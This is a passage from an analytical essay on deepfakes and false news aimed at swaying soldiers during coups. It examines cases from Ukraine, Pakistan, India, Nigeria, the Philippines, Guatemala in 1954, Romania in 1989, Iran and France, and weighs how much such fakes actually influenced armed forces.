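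At 8:33 that evening Radio Trukha, a Russian channel on the messaging app Telegram, posted a fake video of Zaluzhny. In it the fake general said that Zelensky had killed the aide and would kill him next. He blamed the president for the counteroffensive, called civilians onto the streets and urged "all Ukrainian defenders to disobey the criminal orders of their commanders". He told them to take their weapons and enter Kyiv.

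The fake video comes close to a forged order, since Zaluzhny had the right to command the troops it addressed. But it asked them to disobey the officers directly above them, so it could not rely on the habit of obedience as Malet's papers did. A soldier who left the front for Kyiv would have been counting on thousands of others to do the same.

The script used a death from the day before, so the makers must have worked quickly. They reused existing footage, which the Ukrainian fact-checking site StopFake traced to a real address that Zaluzhny recorded on 18 February 2022. StopFake also pointed out flashing light and unnatural eyelid and mouth movements in the fake.

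A second video followed at 2:16 a.m. on another channel, Trukha Barcelona. In it, the fake Zaluzhny complained that the media had, as he expected, called his first appeal a deepfake and Russian propaganda. A general who had really rebelled would face the same denials, so a viewer who believed the second video could take each official rebuttal as further proof that the rebellion was real. The video still contained nothing that only the real general could provide, such as a live appearance or other commanders at his side.

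Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation, a state body, declared the first video a deepfake on 8 November and blamed Russian propagandists who wanted to suggest a clash between the government and the army. It said it had predicted such operations a day earlier. Zelensky told Bloomberg that Ukrainian and partner countries' intelligence services knew of a Russian plan code-named "Maidan 3", after the Kyiv square central to the protests of 2004 and the uprising of 2014.

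The attribution is plausible, since the channel was Russian and Russia stood to gain, but the public evidence for it is thin. StopFake noted that Radio Trukha's own description says it also publishes humorous content. The person who posted the clip may have meant it as a joke, or the description may have been cover for something more serious. The intent mattered little once other people copied the clip without the description. Myth Detector's *A DEEPFAKE Video Was Used to Announce Zaluzhnyi's Ouster* found Georgian and Russian-language Facebook accounts presenting it on 7 and 8 November as the announcement of a military coup.

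Some of those accounts also repeated Aryev's claim that the defence minister was removing Zaluzhny. The minister, Rustem Umerov, did not name Aryev but called the claim a lie that divided Ukrainians and did more harm than Russian disinformation. He had a point, since a false report from a sitting member of parliament gave Zaluzhny an apparent motive for the statement faked in his name, and the deepfake's makers could not have supplied that motive themselves.

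In February 2024, as reports spread that Zelensky was removing Zaluzhny, Russian Telegram channels circulated another video, in which the general appeared to respond to his dismissal by urging the troops to march on Kyiv and seize power. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Russian propagandists spread fresh fake news about Zaluzhnyi*, a government communications centre found that the makers had altered the colours and blurred the background of his Armed Forces Day address of 6 December 2023. The timing was better than in November, because this time the dismissal was real and only the general's response was invented. Zelensky replaced Zaluzhny on 8 February. The general left without resisting, and no troops marched.

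### Soldiers whom nobody can find

Other fakes attributed the same idea to ordinary soldiers. In a TikTok video, people presented as soldiers of Ukraine's 153rd territorial defence battalion called for the overthrow of the constitutional order. UNN's *the Center for Combating Disinformation refuted a video from alleged TRO fighters*, probably from early 2024, reports that the centre called the video a deepfake and that the battalion's parent brigade, the 117th, confirmed that the people shown had never served there.

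In another set of videos, a man who claimed to belong to the 114th territorial defence brigade called on troops to "march on Kyiv". The centre contacted the brigade, which had no such soldier. Ukrinform's *Russian propaganda spreading fake videos featuring alleged Ukrainian soldier* reports that the centre believes the man was a Russian actor and claims that Russia's defence ministry funds a studio specialising in such performances. If he was an actor, the videos were cheapfakes.

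Naming a real unit makes an invented soldier more believable, but the unit can then check its rolls. The makers of three Pakistani videos in July 2025 avoided that risk by leaving the speakers unidentified. Their target was Field Marshal Asim Munir, the army chief. The government had promoted him in May to a rank that only one earlier officer had held. In the video of 17 July, an officer tells a colleague that the time has come for "a decisive step" against Munir. In the other two, posted on 3 and 19 July, an officer sitting among colleagues says on the phone that Munir's power is about to end. One of them claims to have a "confirmed report".

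The officers list grievances, including the shooting of protesters and the abduction of opponents. But their main claim is that Munir is finished, which is what Singh would have advised a plotter to announce. The images were less skilfully made. The men barely move below the neck, one uniform carries the misspelt rank "BRIGIDER", and a flag patch has a circle where Pakistan's crescent and star should be.

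All three videos carried the words "creative content", and two added that the character was fictional. Soch Fact Check, a Pakistani organisation, investigated them anyway because many users seemed to think they were real. Its detection tools put the chance that the 3 July clip was AI-generated at 31.4%, 93% and 97%. The people who shared the videos appeared to be hardline supporters of Imran Khan, the imprisoned former prime minister, but this does not identify who made them.

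A year later, Indian officials faced a harder version of this problem during protests led by a group called the Cockroach Janata Party over a leaked medical school entrance exam paper. By 24 July 2026, officials had found nearly twenty videos in which men in army uniform criticised the government over the leak. Prokerala's *Intelligence agencies warn of deepfake campaign targeting Army amid CJP protests* reports that investigators struggled to identify anyone in them because the uniforms had no name tags or insignia. Accounts posted the videos, let them spread for a few hours and then deleted them.

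Officials treated the missing insignia and quick deletions as signs of a disinformation campaign. They may well be right, since the protests had already attracted other fakes. But a real soldier who wanted to complain without facing a court-martial would also take off his name tag and delete the video that evening, and the officials had not shown which of the twenty were real soldiers.

Some people who make videos of invented soldiers have no political motive. In April 2026 PolitiFact examined AI-made videos of weeping American soldiers, one with more than 764,000 views, on accounts that were selling things. Lead Stories' *Video Does NOT Show Real Ukrainian Soldier Crying And Begging For Help* (2026) found that a video of a sobbing 23-year-old conscript was still circulating in August, about a year after it first appeared. Its maker had probably used the face of a streamer based in Russia.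 Such videos may damage morale, but an officer can't learn from them which side other soldiers would take in a coup.

### Chiefs with a complaint

The day after the warning about unidentified soldiers, the Indian government's fact-checking unit denied the authenticity of a video showing General N.S. Raja Subramani, the chief of defence staff and the country's most senior officer. In it he appeared to say that more than 30,000 soldiers had resigned because their children had been beaten at Jantar Mantar, the protest site in New Delhi. He also appeared to ask the prime minister, Narendra Modi, to make the education minister step down, adding, "Otherwise, our armed forces will be divided."

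In the real clip, Subramani invites people to a football tournament. CyberPeace's *AI-generated video falsely claims CDS Raja Subramani confirmed resignation* traced it to a 21 July post by the army's Eastern Command by searching for a matching frame. The fact-checking unit also published the original and blamed Pakistani propaganda accounts for the fake. IANS's *Govt debunks Pak accounts spreading fake AI-generated video of CDS Gen Subramani* (2026) repeats the accusation, but the unit's statement gave no evidence for it. Pakistani accounts had a motive because India and Pakistan had fought in May 2025, but so did Indians who wanted the minister gone.

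The fake Subramani is subtler than the fake Zaluzhny. He does not break with the government, and a viewer who would laugh at a call to storm the capital might believe that a worried general had asked for leniency. The part that might affect other soldiers, the claim of 30,000 resignations, is also the weakest. India's army has about 1.2 million soldiers, so 30,000 resignations would be 2.5% of them, or about twenty from an average battalion of 800. The video probably had a better chance with civilians, who could not see for themselves whether twenty people had left a battalion, as any soldier could.

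The makers of these videos seem to like ceremonies, which supply recent, official footage of a general speaking to the camera. The Indian army changed chiefs on 30 June 2026, and within days altered versions of the outgoing chief's farewell and his successor's first address appeared. BOOM's *Videos of Indian Army chiefs criticising withholding of Op Sindoor deaths* traced both to real news clips. In the fakes, both men criticise the government for concealing deaths in the 2025 fighting with Pakistan. In one version the outgoing chief, General Upendra Dwivedi, says he resigned in protest, but Fact Crescendo's *Former Chief Of The Army Staff, General Upendra Dwivedi, Did Not Say* (2026) found no such statement in his farewell.

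In October, social media accounts falsely claimed that Modi was preparing to remove his successor, General Dhiraj Seth. IANS's *Army trashes 'claim' of Gen Dhiraj Seth's removal* (2026) reports that the army again blamed Pakistan. The story resembled Aryev's deleted post and did not involve a fake general. The Ukrainian case suggests that a forger could use such a rumour of dismissal as the reason for an invented revolt.

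Nigeria's Defence Headquarters denied three videos in 2026 involving its chief of defence staff, General Olufemi Oluyede. In January he appeared to announce forced recruitment of everyone aged 18 and over. Arise News' *Viral Video On Compulsory Recruitment Is Fake, Malicious* reported that the video was fake. It could alarm people, but it did not suggest that he had taken a side. In June the headquarters rejected a second video, which some people had captioned as showing the chief of the army (allAfrica, *DHQ Debunks Viral Video Falsely Portraying Military Chiefs*, 2026). The third, which it denied on 27 August, misrepresented Oluyede's allegiance by making him appear to favour one side in party politics, with a general election due early in 2027.

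People outside the headquarters could learn little from the August denial. Both The Guardian Nigeria's *DHQ raises alarm over AI video linking CDS to politics* and Obi, in *DHQ Debunks AI-Generated Video Falsely Attributed to CDS Oluyede*, report that the video was false and that the armed forces are neutral. Neither account of the statement names the party that Oluyede supposedly favoured, repeats his supposed words or identifies the original footage. The denial is probably true, but a headquarters hiding a real indiscretion could have published the same text. India, by contrast, published the football clip, which gave viewers something to check.

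### The colonel who meant it

The Philippines is the hardest case, because real appeals to the army, fakes and one genuine declaration all circulated within a few months. In September 2025 a scandal over bogus flood-control projects brought large protests against President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. On 20 September eight retired generals and colonels visited General Romeo Brawner, the chief of staff, at his headquarters. According to OODA Loop's *How Philippine military chief foiled 'soft coup' bid to undermine Marcos*, Brawner said they had urged him to tackle corruption, but other sources described a push for the military to drop Marcos and back the vice president, Sara Duterte.

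Brawner later acknowledged that retired officers had also tried to recruit younger commanders. "None of our members heeded those calls," he told foreign correspondents, according to the Inquirer's *Brawner denies ouster plot, warns coup would 'set PH back years'* (2025). Given these recruitment attempts, a Filipino officer who saw a post about disloyal generals that autumn had some reason to take it seriously.

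Many of the posts were crude. One YouTube video claimed that the army had turned its back on Marcos, but its photograph showed two retired generals of the national police, a civilian force. Solis, a fact-checker at PressOne.PH, counted 3,845 views. In December the armed forces warned about a channel with AI-generated videos of General Brawner, some of which had drawn up to 97,000 viewers. The titles visible in Inquirer's *AFP flags deepfake videos of chief Brawner* were mostly about the war in Ukraine, and there is no sign that any of the videos showed him taking sides against Marcos.

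Then, on Friday 9 January 2026, a statement spread in which Colonel Audie Mongao, who led a support group in the army's training command, withdrew his "personal support" from the president. No serving officer had done this during the scandal. A careful reader that morning would have had plenty of reasons to suspect a forgery:

- It was text, and people were passing it around as a screenshot, so there was no face or voice to examine.
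- Two wordings were in circulation. The one in SunStar's *AFP officer returns, cooperates after withdrawal of support to PBBM post* (2026) opens with an Islamic greeting and includes a service number. The one quoted by Sigales, in *Army sacks colonel who withdrew support from Marcos; probe set*, says that Marcos has lost his "moral ascendancy" and reaffirms support for the armed forces and the state.
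- The first version is dated Friday, although Mongao's commander said he had relieved him on Thursday night because of it.
- Mongao was on a New Year's break and his commander could not reach him.
- One of the people sharing it was Romeo Poquiz, the retired general who had led the September visit to Brawner. The police had arrested Poquiz four days earlier for inciting sedition.

The statement was genuine. The army's spokesman said the command had verified the post, and at 7:30 that evening Mongao returned to military control and began cooperating with the investigation. The date may have an ordinary explanation, such as a post written on Thursday night and dated for the next morning, but nobody seems to have explained it publicly.

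The text of the post could not have shown whether it was genuine. The strongest evidence that it was genuine was that the army admitted something it would much rather have denied, and that Mongao then reported to his commander and did not disown the post. In February the head of the army approved a court-martial under Article of War 63, which penalises disrespect towards the president, according to Manila Bulletin's *Army chief approves court martial for colonel who withdrew support from Marcos* (2026).

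Vic Rodriguez, Marcos's former executive secretary, praised Mongao as a principled officer when the armed forces had neither confirmed nor denied the statement (Balita 2026). The statement turned out to be genuine, but Rodriguez would presumably have responded the same way to a convincing fake.

Forgers soon exploited the genuine case. By 17 January the armed forces were denying a "breaking news" post claiming that generals had abandoned Marcos for Duterte. Another post paired a photograph of Edgard Arevalo, a retired marine general, with an invented appeal for the president to make "the ultimate sacrifice". The page responsible had 25,000 followers and a name much like a newspaper's, according to Manila Bulletin's *Fake news 'yan! AFP flags socmed posts claiming military rift* (2026).

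The army's honesty about Mongao, though embarrassing, should have made these denials more believable. Suppose that one in ten such declarations is genuine. If an army denies all of them, an officer learns nothing from a denial, and the chance that the declaration is genuine stays at 10%. If it denies every fake but admits half of the genuine ones, then out of a hundred declarations it denies 95, of which five are genuine, so the chance after a denial falls to about 5%. If it admits all the genuine ones, the chance falls to zero.

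Rumours returned in June 2026 during a crisis in the Philippine Senate. Posts used Brawner's picture to promote mass protests, and a story spread that politicians' supporters would occupy the presidential palace on 12 June, Independence Day (Manila Bulletin's *AFP warns against use of Brawner's image in propaganda posts* (2026)). In November, VERA Files' *AI-GENERATED photo falsely shows Army division's support for Bato dela Rosa* (2026) debunked a picture of troops from the 10th Infantry Division backing a senator. Invented support from a division would be more useful than invented support from a colonel, but the division's headquarters can deny it.

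### Did any soldiers act?

There is no documented case of a unit that moved, refused an order or changed sides because of any of these fakes. Most of the evidence that the fakes had no such effect comes from the armed forces concerned, which have reason to play down trouble. The Philippine military reported in June that it had detected no threat from within its ranks (Sadongdong, 2026, *AFP Chief sees no threats 'within' the military*). Two days later, *Philippine military chief assures no political intervention amid Senate turmoil* (Robles, 2026) reported Brawner's promise to stay out of politics "despite some unease within the ranks". But the corruption scandal was real and could explain the unease by itself.

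None of the cases clearly falls within a contested transfer of power.

| Case | Were rivals claiming power? | Known effect of the fakes on a unit |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2023–24 | No. The fakes invented the challenge to Zelensky | None |
| Pakistan, 2025 | Partly. Khan's party disputed the 2024 election, but nobody else claimed to command the army | None |
| Philippines, 2025–26 | Nearly. Retired officers pressed the army to abandon Marcos, but no rival government appeared | None |
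| India, 2026 | No. The protests were about a leaked exam | None |
| Nigeria, 2026 | No. An election was approaching | None |

Fakes that fail in calm conditions may still be dangerous on the first night of a real coup, which limits what the missing effects can prove. In the earlier worked example, a convincing video won over a commander who already gave the rebels a 30% chance. In a country with no visible revolt, the same commander might start at 1%, and the same video would raise the estimate to only about 8%. To raise it to the two-thirds at which the commander would join, the video would have to be roughly 200 times more likely to appear when rebels were winning than when they were not, and very little on Telegram or TikTok meets that standard.

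Even Mongao's genuine declaration had little effect in the Philippines. He commanded a training support group, spoke only for himself and did not call on anyone to follow him, and no unit did. Fake declarations that had no more effect than his may have failed because soldiers recognized them as fake or did not want to revolt.

Mongao's case also suggests that a forged statement can do harm even if no soldier believes it. His commander removed him on Thursday night, saying this would preserve discipline while the army checked the facts. The check confirmed that the post was genuine. If it had been forged, a loyal officer would have lost his command, at least until he could prove he hadn't written it. The fake Zaluzhny videos could have done similar damage by making Zelensky distrust a general he was already thinking of replacing. During a struggle for power, a president who suspends commanders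 before investigating could remove the officers most likely to defend the government.

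## False news that power has changed hands

A forger who can't imitate a general convincingly can instead publish a false news report that power has changed hands or is about to, for example that the president has fled or that an unnamed colonel is in charge. The report gives no orders and doesn't require impersonating anyone well known. A president who is still in the palace can disprove it by going on the air, so it is most likely to work when the leader has no working channel or when few people still believe him.

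The channel can matter more than the wording. Soldiers usually guard a state broadcaster, so rebels can seldom speak on it unless they have beaten the guards or won them over. Even a colonel who thinks the announcer is lying therefore learns something from the broadcast. The commander in the earlier example gives the rebels a 30% chance of winning and will join them at two thirds. If rebels get onto state television in 60% of the coups they are winning and 10% of those they are losing, their appearance there raises the commander's estimate to 72%, which is enough for the commander to join them, almost whatever they say.

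Hacking weakens this evidence, as easy forgery weakened the video in that example. Whoever aired the fake Putin address in 2023 did it without occupying a studio. If losing rebels can get on the air 20% of the time, the estimate rises to only 56%. A TikTok clip that imitates a news bulletin is even weaker evidence, because anyone can make one.

### The Voice of Liberation, Guatemala 1954

Jacobo Árbenz was an army colonel whom Guatemalans had elected president. His land reform took idle land from large owners, including the American-owned United Fruit Company, and US officials feared that local communists would use it to organise the peasants. In 1954 the CIA backed an exiled officer, Carlos Castillo Armas, who was to invade from Honduras with about 480 men against an army of about 5,000. The CIA did not expect the invaders to win a war. The basic idea, according to a draft memorandum of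 1 June in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, Guatemala, 1952-1954*, was that the army itself "must move against the regime".

On 1 May a new station calling itself the Voice of Liberation began broadcasting on short wave. Its announcers claimed to be speaking from deep in the jungle, but a small team of Guatemalans was recording the programmes in Miami under David Atlee Phillips, a former actor working for the CIA. Couriers flew the tapes to a transmitter in Honduras or Nicaragua (accounts disagree). Between songs and bawdy jokes, the announcers threatened officials and told soldiers to defend the country from foreign ideas. The plan was to win listeners' trust first and cause panic when the invasion began, in the manner of Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about Martians.

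People in the capital could barely hear the CIA's radio station at first. In mid-May, the state station went off the air for about three weeks to install a new antenna. Radio Survivor's *How the CIA used radio in the 1954 Guatemala coup* quotes the journalist Tim Weiner, who wrote that the CIA's David Atlee Phillips moved his broadcasts next to the vacant frequency, so that people looking for the government's news found his instead. They heard reports of uprisings and defections that had never happened, and of plots to poison wells.

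Howard Hunt, the CIA's propaganda chief for the operation, said in an interview published by the National Security Archive that the CIA's transmitter was strong enough to override the national station, a technique borrowed from the Second World War. According to Hunt, nobody could hear Árbenz when he tried to address the country, and the rebel station was announcing that he and his cabinet had fled. This "propaganda hypothesis" came true after a couple of days.

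Hunt's version is too neat, because the CIA's transmitter did not silence Árbenz on the night he resigned. Árbenz announced his resignation in a nationwide broadcast at 9:10 p.m. on 27 June, and within four hours the US ambassador, John Peurifoy, had cabled Washington about how anti-American the broadcast was, according to a document published by the Office of the Historian.

The station took over the government's place on the dial, but it called itself a rebel voice, and nobody who listened for a minute could have mistaken it for the state broadcaster. At least once, though, it did borrow the government's authority, by reading out a message in the name of the chief of police. Bunk's *The (Literally) Unbelievable Story of the Original Fake News Network* reproduces the message, which told provincial governors to jail anti-communist mayors and shoot them if anyone attacked. The forged order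 was meant for the public to overhear, and it could work without the governors obeying it, so long as the public believed they might.

Foreign reporters made the station more convincing. Lusher (2010), in *SUCCESS*, notes that its operators hid its location so well that correspondents of The New York Times and Time used it as a source. A Guatemalan officer who read the same news in an American newspaper might have taken that as independent confirmation, though both reports came from Phillips's scriptwriters.

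### What the rebels were really doing

Castillo Armas crossed the border on the evening of 18 June in a battered station wagon. The radio station reported a battle at Esquipulas and said it did not yet have a count of the dead. Esquipulas, a few miles inside the country, had only a small police force to defend it, and the rebels took two days to get there.

Elsewhere the rebels did badly. At Gualán a lieutenant and thirty soldiers fought off 122 rebels for 36 hours, and only thirty of the attackers escaped death or capture. At Puerto Barrios policemen and hastily armed dock workers drove off the largest rebel force, most of which fled to Honduras and refused to fight again. Salvadoran police had arrested another group before it reached the border. By the third day the rebels had lost about half their men, but the station later reported that rebel columns were converging on the capital.

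The false news frightened Guatemala City for about two days. Many residents fled or hid when the invasion began, but by 20 June the CIA's people there were reporting that the government had recovered its nerve and that some residents thought the uprising was a farce.

The main body of the army had meanwhile gone by rail to Zacapa, where it was supposed to meet and destroy the invaders, but it never did. On 23 June a communist official visited and found the officers cowering in their barracks. Árbenz sent an officer he trusted to check, who came back with a message from the commanders. They said that the Americans were threatening the country because of Árbenz and his communist friends, and that unless he resigned the army would march on the capital and remove him. The garrison at Chiquimula, about 150 men, surrendered to the rebels without a fight. On 27 June Colonel Carlos Enrique Díaz,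 the head of the armed forces, told Peurifoy that the president "could not continue without army support". Árbenz handed Díaz the presidency that evening.

### Radio or the Marines?

The officers' message is the best evidence of why they stopped fighting, and it mentioned Americans rather than rebel columns. Officers at Zacapa were also the least likely to believe reports of invented columns, because they had scouts and a railway, and their comrades had just beaten the rebels at Gualán. The CIA tried breaking into military radio channels with stories of defeats at the front, but saw no effect.

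The Foreign Service Journal (2004) quotes the historian Douglas Kraft as saying that senior officers began to fear an American invasion if the rebel incursion failed, and that this fear had reached the troops at Zacapa by 25 June. On this account, the officers knew Castillo Armas was weak but thought beating him was dangerous because the Marines might come next. The station was trying to make him sound stronger on the radio, which would have done little to change their minds.

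One CIA officer had predicted this in a memorandum of 1 June, signed Graham L. Page and also in the Office of the Historian's collection. Page warned that several senior officers detested Castillo Armas and that his involvement would probably make them defend the government harder. He thought the threat of US intervention was "the sole lever" that might shift them, and suggested offering them an easy way out, in which they would prevent an invasion by overthrowing Árbenz themselves. The commanders at Zacapa ended up doing something very close to that.

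Hunt denied that his side ever threatened an invasion, and said that a threat would have turned every officer into a patriot. He may be right about the scripts and leaflets, which were his responsibility, but other Americans delivered the threat. US military advisers told Guatemalan officers that Washington would not put up with Árbenz much longer. The US Navy was also stopping ships bound for the country in defiance of international law, and boarded British and French freighters in peacetime. This would have been more convincing to the officers than a radio broadcast.

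The radio may still have had a small effect. Together with the unmarked planes over the capital, it showed that the rebellion had a rich backer, which made American intervention easier to imagine. It may also have influenced civilians. By 26 June the station was telling them that the capital was about to fall, and when Árbenz tried to arm the unions that day, only a handful of people came for weapons. But the army had given him its ultimatum on 25 June, before this attempt to arm civilians.

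People in the CIA gave the radio far more credit. According to Lusher, Phillips wrote in his memoir that there was "unrest everywhere" within a week of the first broadcast. But the CIA's weekly reports from Guatemala at the time said the initial sensation had quickly worn off. The agency did not learn what had happened at Zacapa, and nobody questioned the captured Guatemalan officers about it afterwards. CIA officers could see the radio and the planes working in the last days, so they assumed these had broken Árbenz's nerve.

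The CIA used radio again against Fidel Castro. *The Voice of Liberation in Guatemala and Radio Swan* treats the Guatemalan station as a training ground for Radio Swan, which broadcast to Cuba around the Bay of Pigs landing of April 1961. The invasion collapsed within three days. If false news had been decisive in Guatemala in 1954, it should have achieved more in Cuba. Castro's army was made up of men who had fought for his revolution or joined it, and five days before the landing President Kennedy had publicly ruled out using American forces. Both differences from Guatemala suggest that the army's loyalties or its fear of the Marines mattered more than false news in 1954, though two cases can't separate them.

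### The pilot who would not speak

The most repeated story about the Voice of Liberation comes from Phillips. An air force officer had fled Guatemala but refused to record an appeal to his fellow pilots because his family was still there. The radio team gave him plenty to drink and asked what he would have said if he had agreed. They secretly recorded his answer, edited it and broadcast it. Árbenz then grounded his air force, fearing that other pilots would join the rebels.

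If this happened, the broadcast was a cheapfake that used a real defector's voice for an appeal he had not made.

Parts of the story have support. Rodolfo Mendoza Azurdia, a retired chief of staff of the air force, fled in a small plane on 5 June. The full file title of a one-page CIA record, *KUGOWN/SHERWOOD* (1954), includes the words "Pilot Defection Propaganda". SHERWOOD was the agency's codename for the radio operation, so the team was at least working on the subject. Time's *Battle of the Backyard* reported that at least four pilots had taken refuge in the Salvadoran embassy.

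The evidence for the secret recording and the grounding is much weaker, and comes chiefly from a man whose career the operation had made. Time magazine also gives a simpler reason why the government's planes stayed on the ground. Árbenz had a few lightly armed training planes, while Castillo Armas had Thunderbolt fighters. Having already lost four pilots, Árbenz would have hesitated to send up the rest, with or without a broadcast. The story of the drunken recording may well be true, but it is doubtful that the recording grounded the air force.

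### Manila, February 1986

In the Philippines, an announcement that the president had fled came about a day and a half before he did. Ferdinand Marcos claimed to have won the snap election of 7 February 1986, but his opponent, Corazon Aquino, and many observers said he had stolen it. On 22 February the defence minister, Juan Ponce Enrile, and the deputy chief of staff, General Fidel Ramos, broke with Marcos and shut themselves up in two military camps in Manila. Radio Veritas, a Catholic station, broadcast the archbishop's call for people to protect them, and huge crowds filled the avenue outside. Soldiers then wrecked the station's main transmitter, but its announcer, June Keithley, secretly moved to another station and kept broadcasting.

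Early on 24 February Keithley reported that Marcos had left the country. People cheered and wept in the road, and Ramos and Enrile came out to celebrate with them. At about nine o'clock Marcos, still in Manila, appeared live on the government's Channel 4. Viewers saw General Fabian Ver, the chief of staff, ask him for permission to attack the rebel camp, and Marcos refused. The broadcast then cut out because rebel soldiers had captured the station.

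Some people later suspected that the rebels had planted the report to encourage defections, but it may equally have been a rumour that a tired announcer wanted to believe. Its effect on the armed forces is hard to isolate because so much was happening that morning. The most important defection came at around dawn, when a unit of attack helicopters landed inside the rebel camp. The unit's commander had decided to defect before Keithley spoke.

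Marcos's appearance should have rebutted Keithley's claim, since he was alive, in command and visibly talking to his top general. But he lost the channel in the middle of a sentence, which undid much of the effect. An officer watching at home now knew that Marcos could not hold his own television station, and that everyone else watching had seen the same thing. The blank screen was genuine evidence of who was winning, which Keithley's broadcast had only asserted. Marcos left the palace in American helicopters on the evening of 25 February.

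### Bucharest, December 1989

False news can also turn soldiers against each other when nobody has clearly won. On 22 December 1989 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu fled Bucharest by helicopter from the roof of the Communist Party's headquarters. Protesters reached the television studios and announced that he had fled, and this time the report was true. The army had already begun to side with the crowds. Ion Iliescu, a former party official, became the leader of a new governing council.

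That evening shooting broke out across the city. For days television warned that "terrorists", supposedly fighters from Ceaușescu's secret police, the Securitate, were attacking ministries and the television building. Announcers passed on reports that somebody had poisoned the water, and called on citizens and soldiers to defend one place after another. More than a thousand people died in the revolution, most of them after Ceaușescu fled.

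Soldiers at Otopeni, Bucharest's international airport, were expecting an attack. Commanders had sent young trainees from a school for Securitate troops at Câmpina to reinforce them, and the trainees arrived in three trucks on the morning of 23 December. The defenders opened fire, although both groups were nominally on the new government's side, and killed about forty trainees and several airport workers in a bus.

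An army unit in this position can't easily check who is coming towards it. The Securitate's troops had their own chain of command, and until the previous day they had served the man the army was now fighting. The defenders had heard on television to expect such men. So when an honest message that reinforcements were coming went out amid a stream of false ones, the soldiers holding the guns either didn't believe it or never received it.

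Romanians still disagree about whether anyone planned this. Military prosecutors charged Iliescu, his associate Gelu Voican Voiculescu and the former air force commander Iosif Rus with crimes against humanity. They argue that the new leaders knowingly spread false alarms on television to frighten the country into accepting them, and that Rus interfered without authority in the defence of Otopeni. The accused denied it. Courts repeatedly sent the case back, and Iliescu died in August 2025 without a verdict.

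Some researchers think the prosecutors have blamed the wrong people, and that Securitate gunmen did open fire to try to rescue the regime. Others attribute most of the deaths to panic, with conscripts and newly armed civilians shooting at each other's muzzle flashes in the dark. The explanations are partly compatible, because a few real snipers would have made every later rumour believable, and politicians who found the rumours useful had no reason to correct them. At Otopeni in particular, confusion is enough to explain the deaths, and no trial has upheld the claim that they were deliberately planned.

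### Iranian state television, January 2026

Hackers can now take over a state broadcaster's channels remotely. On the evening of 18 January 2026, three weeks into nationwide protests in Iran, several state television channels began showing Reza Pahlavi, the exiled son of the last shah. Iran International's *Iran state TV channels hacked on satellite* (2026) identifies them as channels on the Badr satellite, which the state broadcaster uses to carry provincial stations across the country.

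Pahlavi's message was genuine. He told the armed forces that they were the national army of Iran, not of the Islamic Republic, and should join the people as soon as possible. His office acknowledged the broadcast, and his campaign shared footage of it. According to Blackburn (2026), in *Hackers target Iran state TV's satellite transmission to broadcast exiled crown prince*, the hackers then showed people in what looked like police uniforms and claimed, without evidence, that other members of the forces had given up their arms and pledged loyalty to the people.

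That claim was meant to tell hesitating officers what other officers were doing. But as Blackburn reports it, the claim named no commander or unit, so an officer had no one to telephone to check it. Some individuals may have done what it described, but the footage could not show how many there were or whether they were police.

The hijack of Iranian state television gave the claim less support than the rebels' capture of Channel 4 in Manila had in 1986, because the Philippine government could not get its channel back. The Iranian broadcaster said that an unknown source had "momentarily disrupted" the signal in some areas, and normal programming resumed. When the usual newsreader returns after a hijack, viewers can see that the government still holds the studio. The Islamic Republic had also survived a 2022 hack that showed pictures of another exiled opposition group, and an eleven-minute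 pirate broadcast by Pahlavi himself in 1986, for which the CIA supplied equipment.

The government had also shut down the internet ten days earlier. Most Iranians therefore couldn't check whether police had really changed sides, which may have made the claim easier to believe, but officers also couldn't learn how many colleagues had seen it. Blackburn notes that many of the clips that reached the outside world probably came from people with Starlink satellite terminals. Foreign viewers could therefore see how many channels the hackers had taken, while an officer in Iran might have known only what was on his own television.

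By that day a US-based monitoring group had counted at least 3,919 deaths in the crackdown. Security forces who had just killed thousands of people had reasons to fear a new government, and no televised oath would remove those reasons. A false report that they were about to lose could persuade some to leave early and others to fight harder.

### A colonel in Paris

On 9 December 2025, a 17-year-old in Burkina Faso posted a video on TikTok, and soon afterwards on Facebook, announcing a coup in France. AI-generated reporters said that an unidentified colonel seemed to have taken power the day before and that demonstrators had come out to support him. The background showed the Eiffel Tower and a police car's flashing blue light. The video received more than 12 million views, according to Arab News' *Burkinabe teen behind viral French ‘coup’ video has no regrets* (2025).

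President Emmanuel Macron said that an African head of state, whom he did not name, had seen a fake video about a coup in France and written to him privately on Facebook to ask what was happening, adding that he was "very worried". Heise online's *Fake news about coup* reports that Macron laughed at first. Then he learned how many people had watched the video, and the French authorities asked Facebook to take it down. Facebook replied that the video did not break its rules. It stayed online until the teenager who had posted it deleted it, after French journalists began calling him.

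He had learned to make such videos from a course on YouTube and had moved into fake news because it drew more traffic. The coup video earned him seven euros. It also led at least five people to ask about his online lessons, which cost ten euros an hour. He told Le Monde that he was sorry and had not meant to get into politics. He told the news agency AFP that he had wanted to scare people, and that he did not regret it, because French media published falsehoods about the Sahel. The two statements don't fit together well, though his low earnings suggest that no political group was paying him.

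The video was useless for swaying French soldiers, and nobody seems to have intended it for that. A French officer could check by looking out of the window or ringing a friend in Paris. The video also gathered its views over a week, and a coup is usually over within a day or two. The people who believed it were far away and had no commanding officer to ask. Military takeovers were also familiar news to them, because officers had seized power in several West African countries since 2020. Foreign governments matter in a real contest for power because they decide whom to recognise and whether to send help. The worried president sent one message to check before acting. He might have had to guess whether the coup was real if the French president had been in hiding and nobody had answered.

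Macron wants the law to allow the removal of false and destabilising information that plainly endangers public safety, and wants platforms to verify that a real person is behind every account. A video like this one would be easy to justify removing, since there had been no coup and the sitting president could say so. Verification would have helped less because, as heise online points out, it would have led investigators to a schoolboy.

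A removal rule is more dangerous during a real struggle for power. The first reports of a genuine coup are usually unconfirmed and always destabilising, and the officials who would ask a platform to delete them are among those fighting for control of the state. A president attempting a self-coup would have even more reason to ask. Routinely deleting coup reports when governments ask would be worse than Meta's answer to France, which looks feeble. A prominent label identifying the video as AI-generated would have prevented most of the harm.

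### False coup reports in West Africa

A more dangerous version of the same hoax spread in Ivory Coast seven months earlier. On 22 May 2025, posts on X claimed that soldiers had overthrown and arrested President Alassane Ouattara, and offered a video of a military operation as proof. The West African fact-checking organisation DUBAWA traced the footage to April 2011, when forces loyal to Ouattara arrested his predecessor, Laurent Gbagbo, who had refused to accept losing an election. The forgers did not need AI because they had real footage of a president's arrest in the same country and only had to misstate the date and the president's identity.

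The next day Ouattara chaired the weekly meeting of his cabinet. DUBAWA classed the rumour as foreign manipulation that had probably come from neighbouring countries, but did not identify who started it. Its explanation is plausible given Ivory Coast's strained relations with the military governments to its north. An Ivorian officer who saw the video had more reason to take it seriously than a French officer would have had in December, because soldiers had seized power in neighbouring Mali, Burkina Faso and Guinea within the previous five years.

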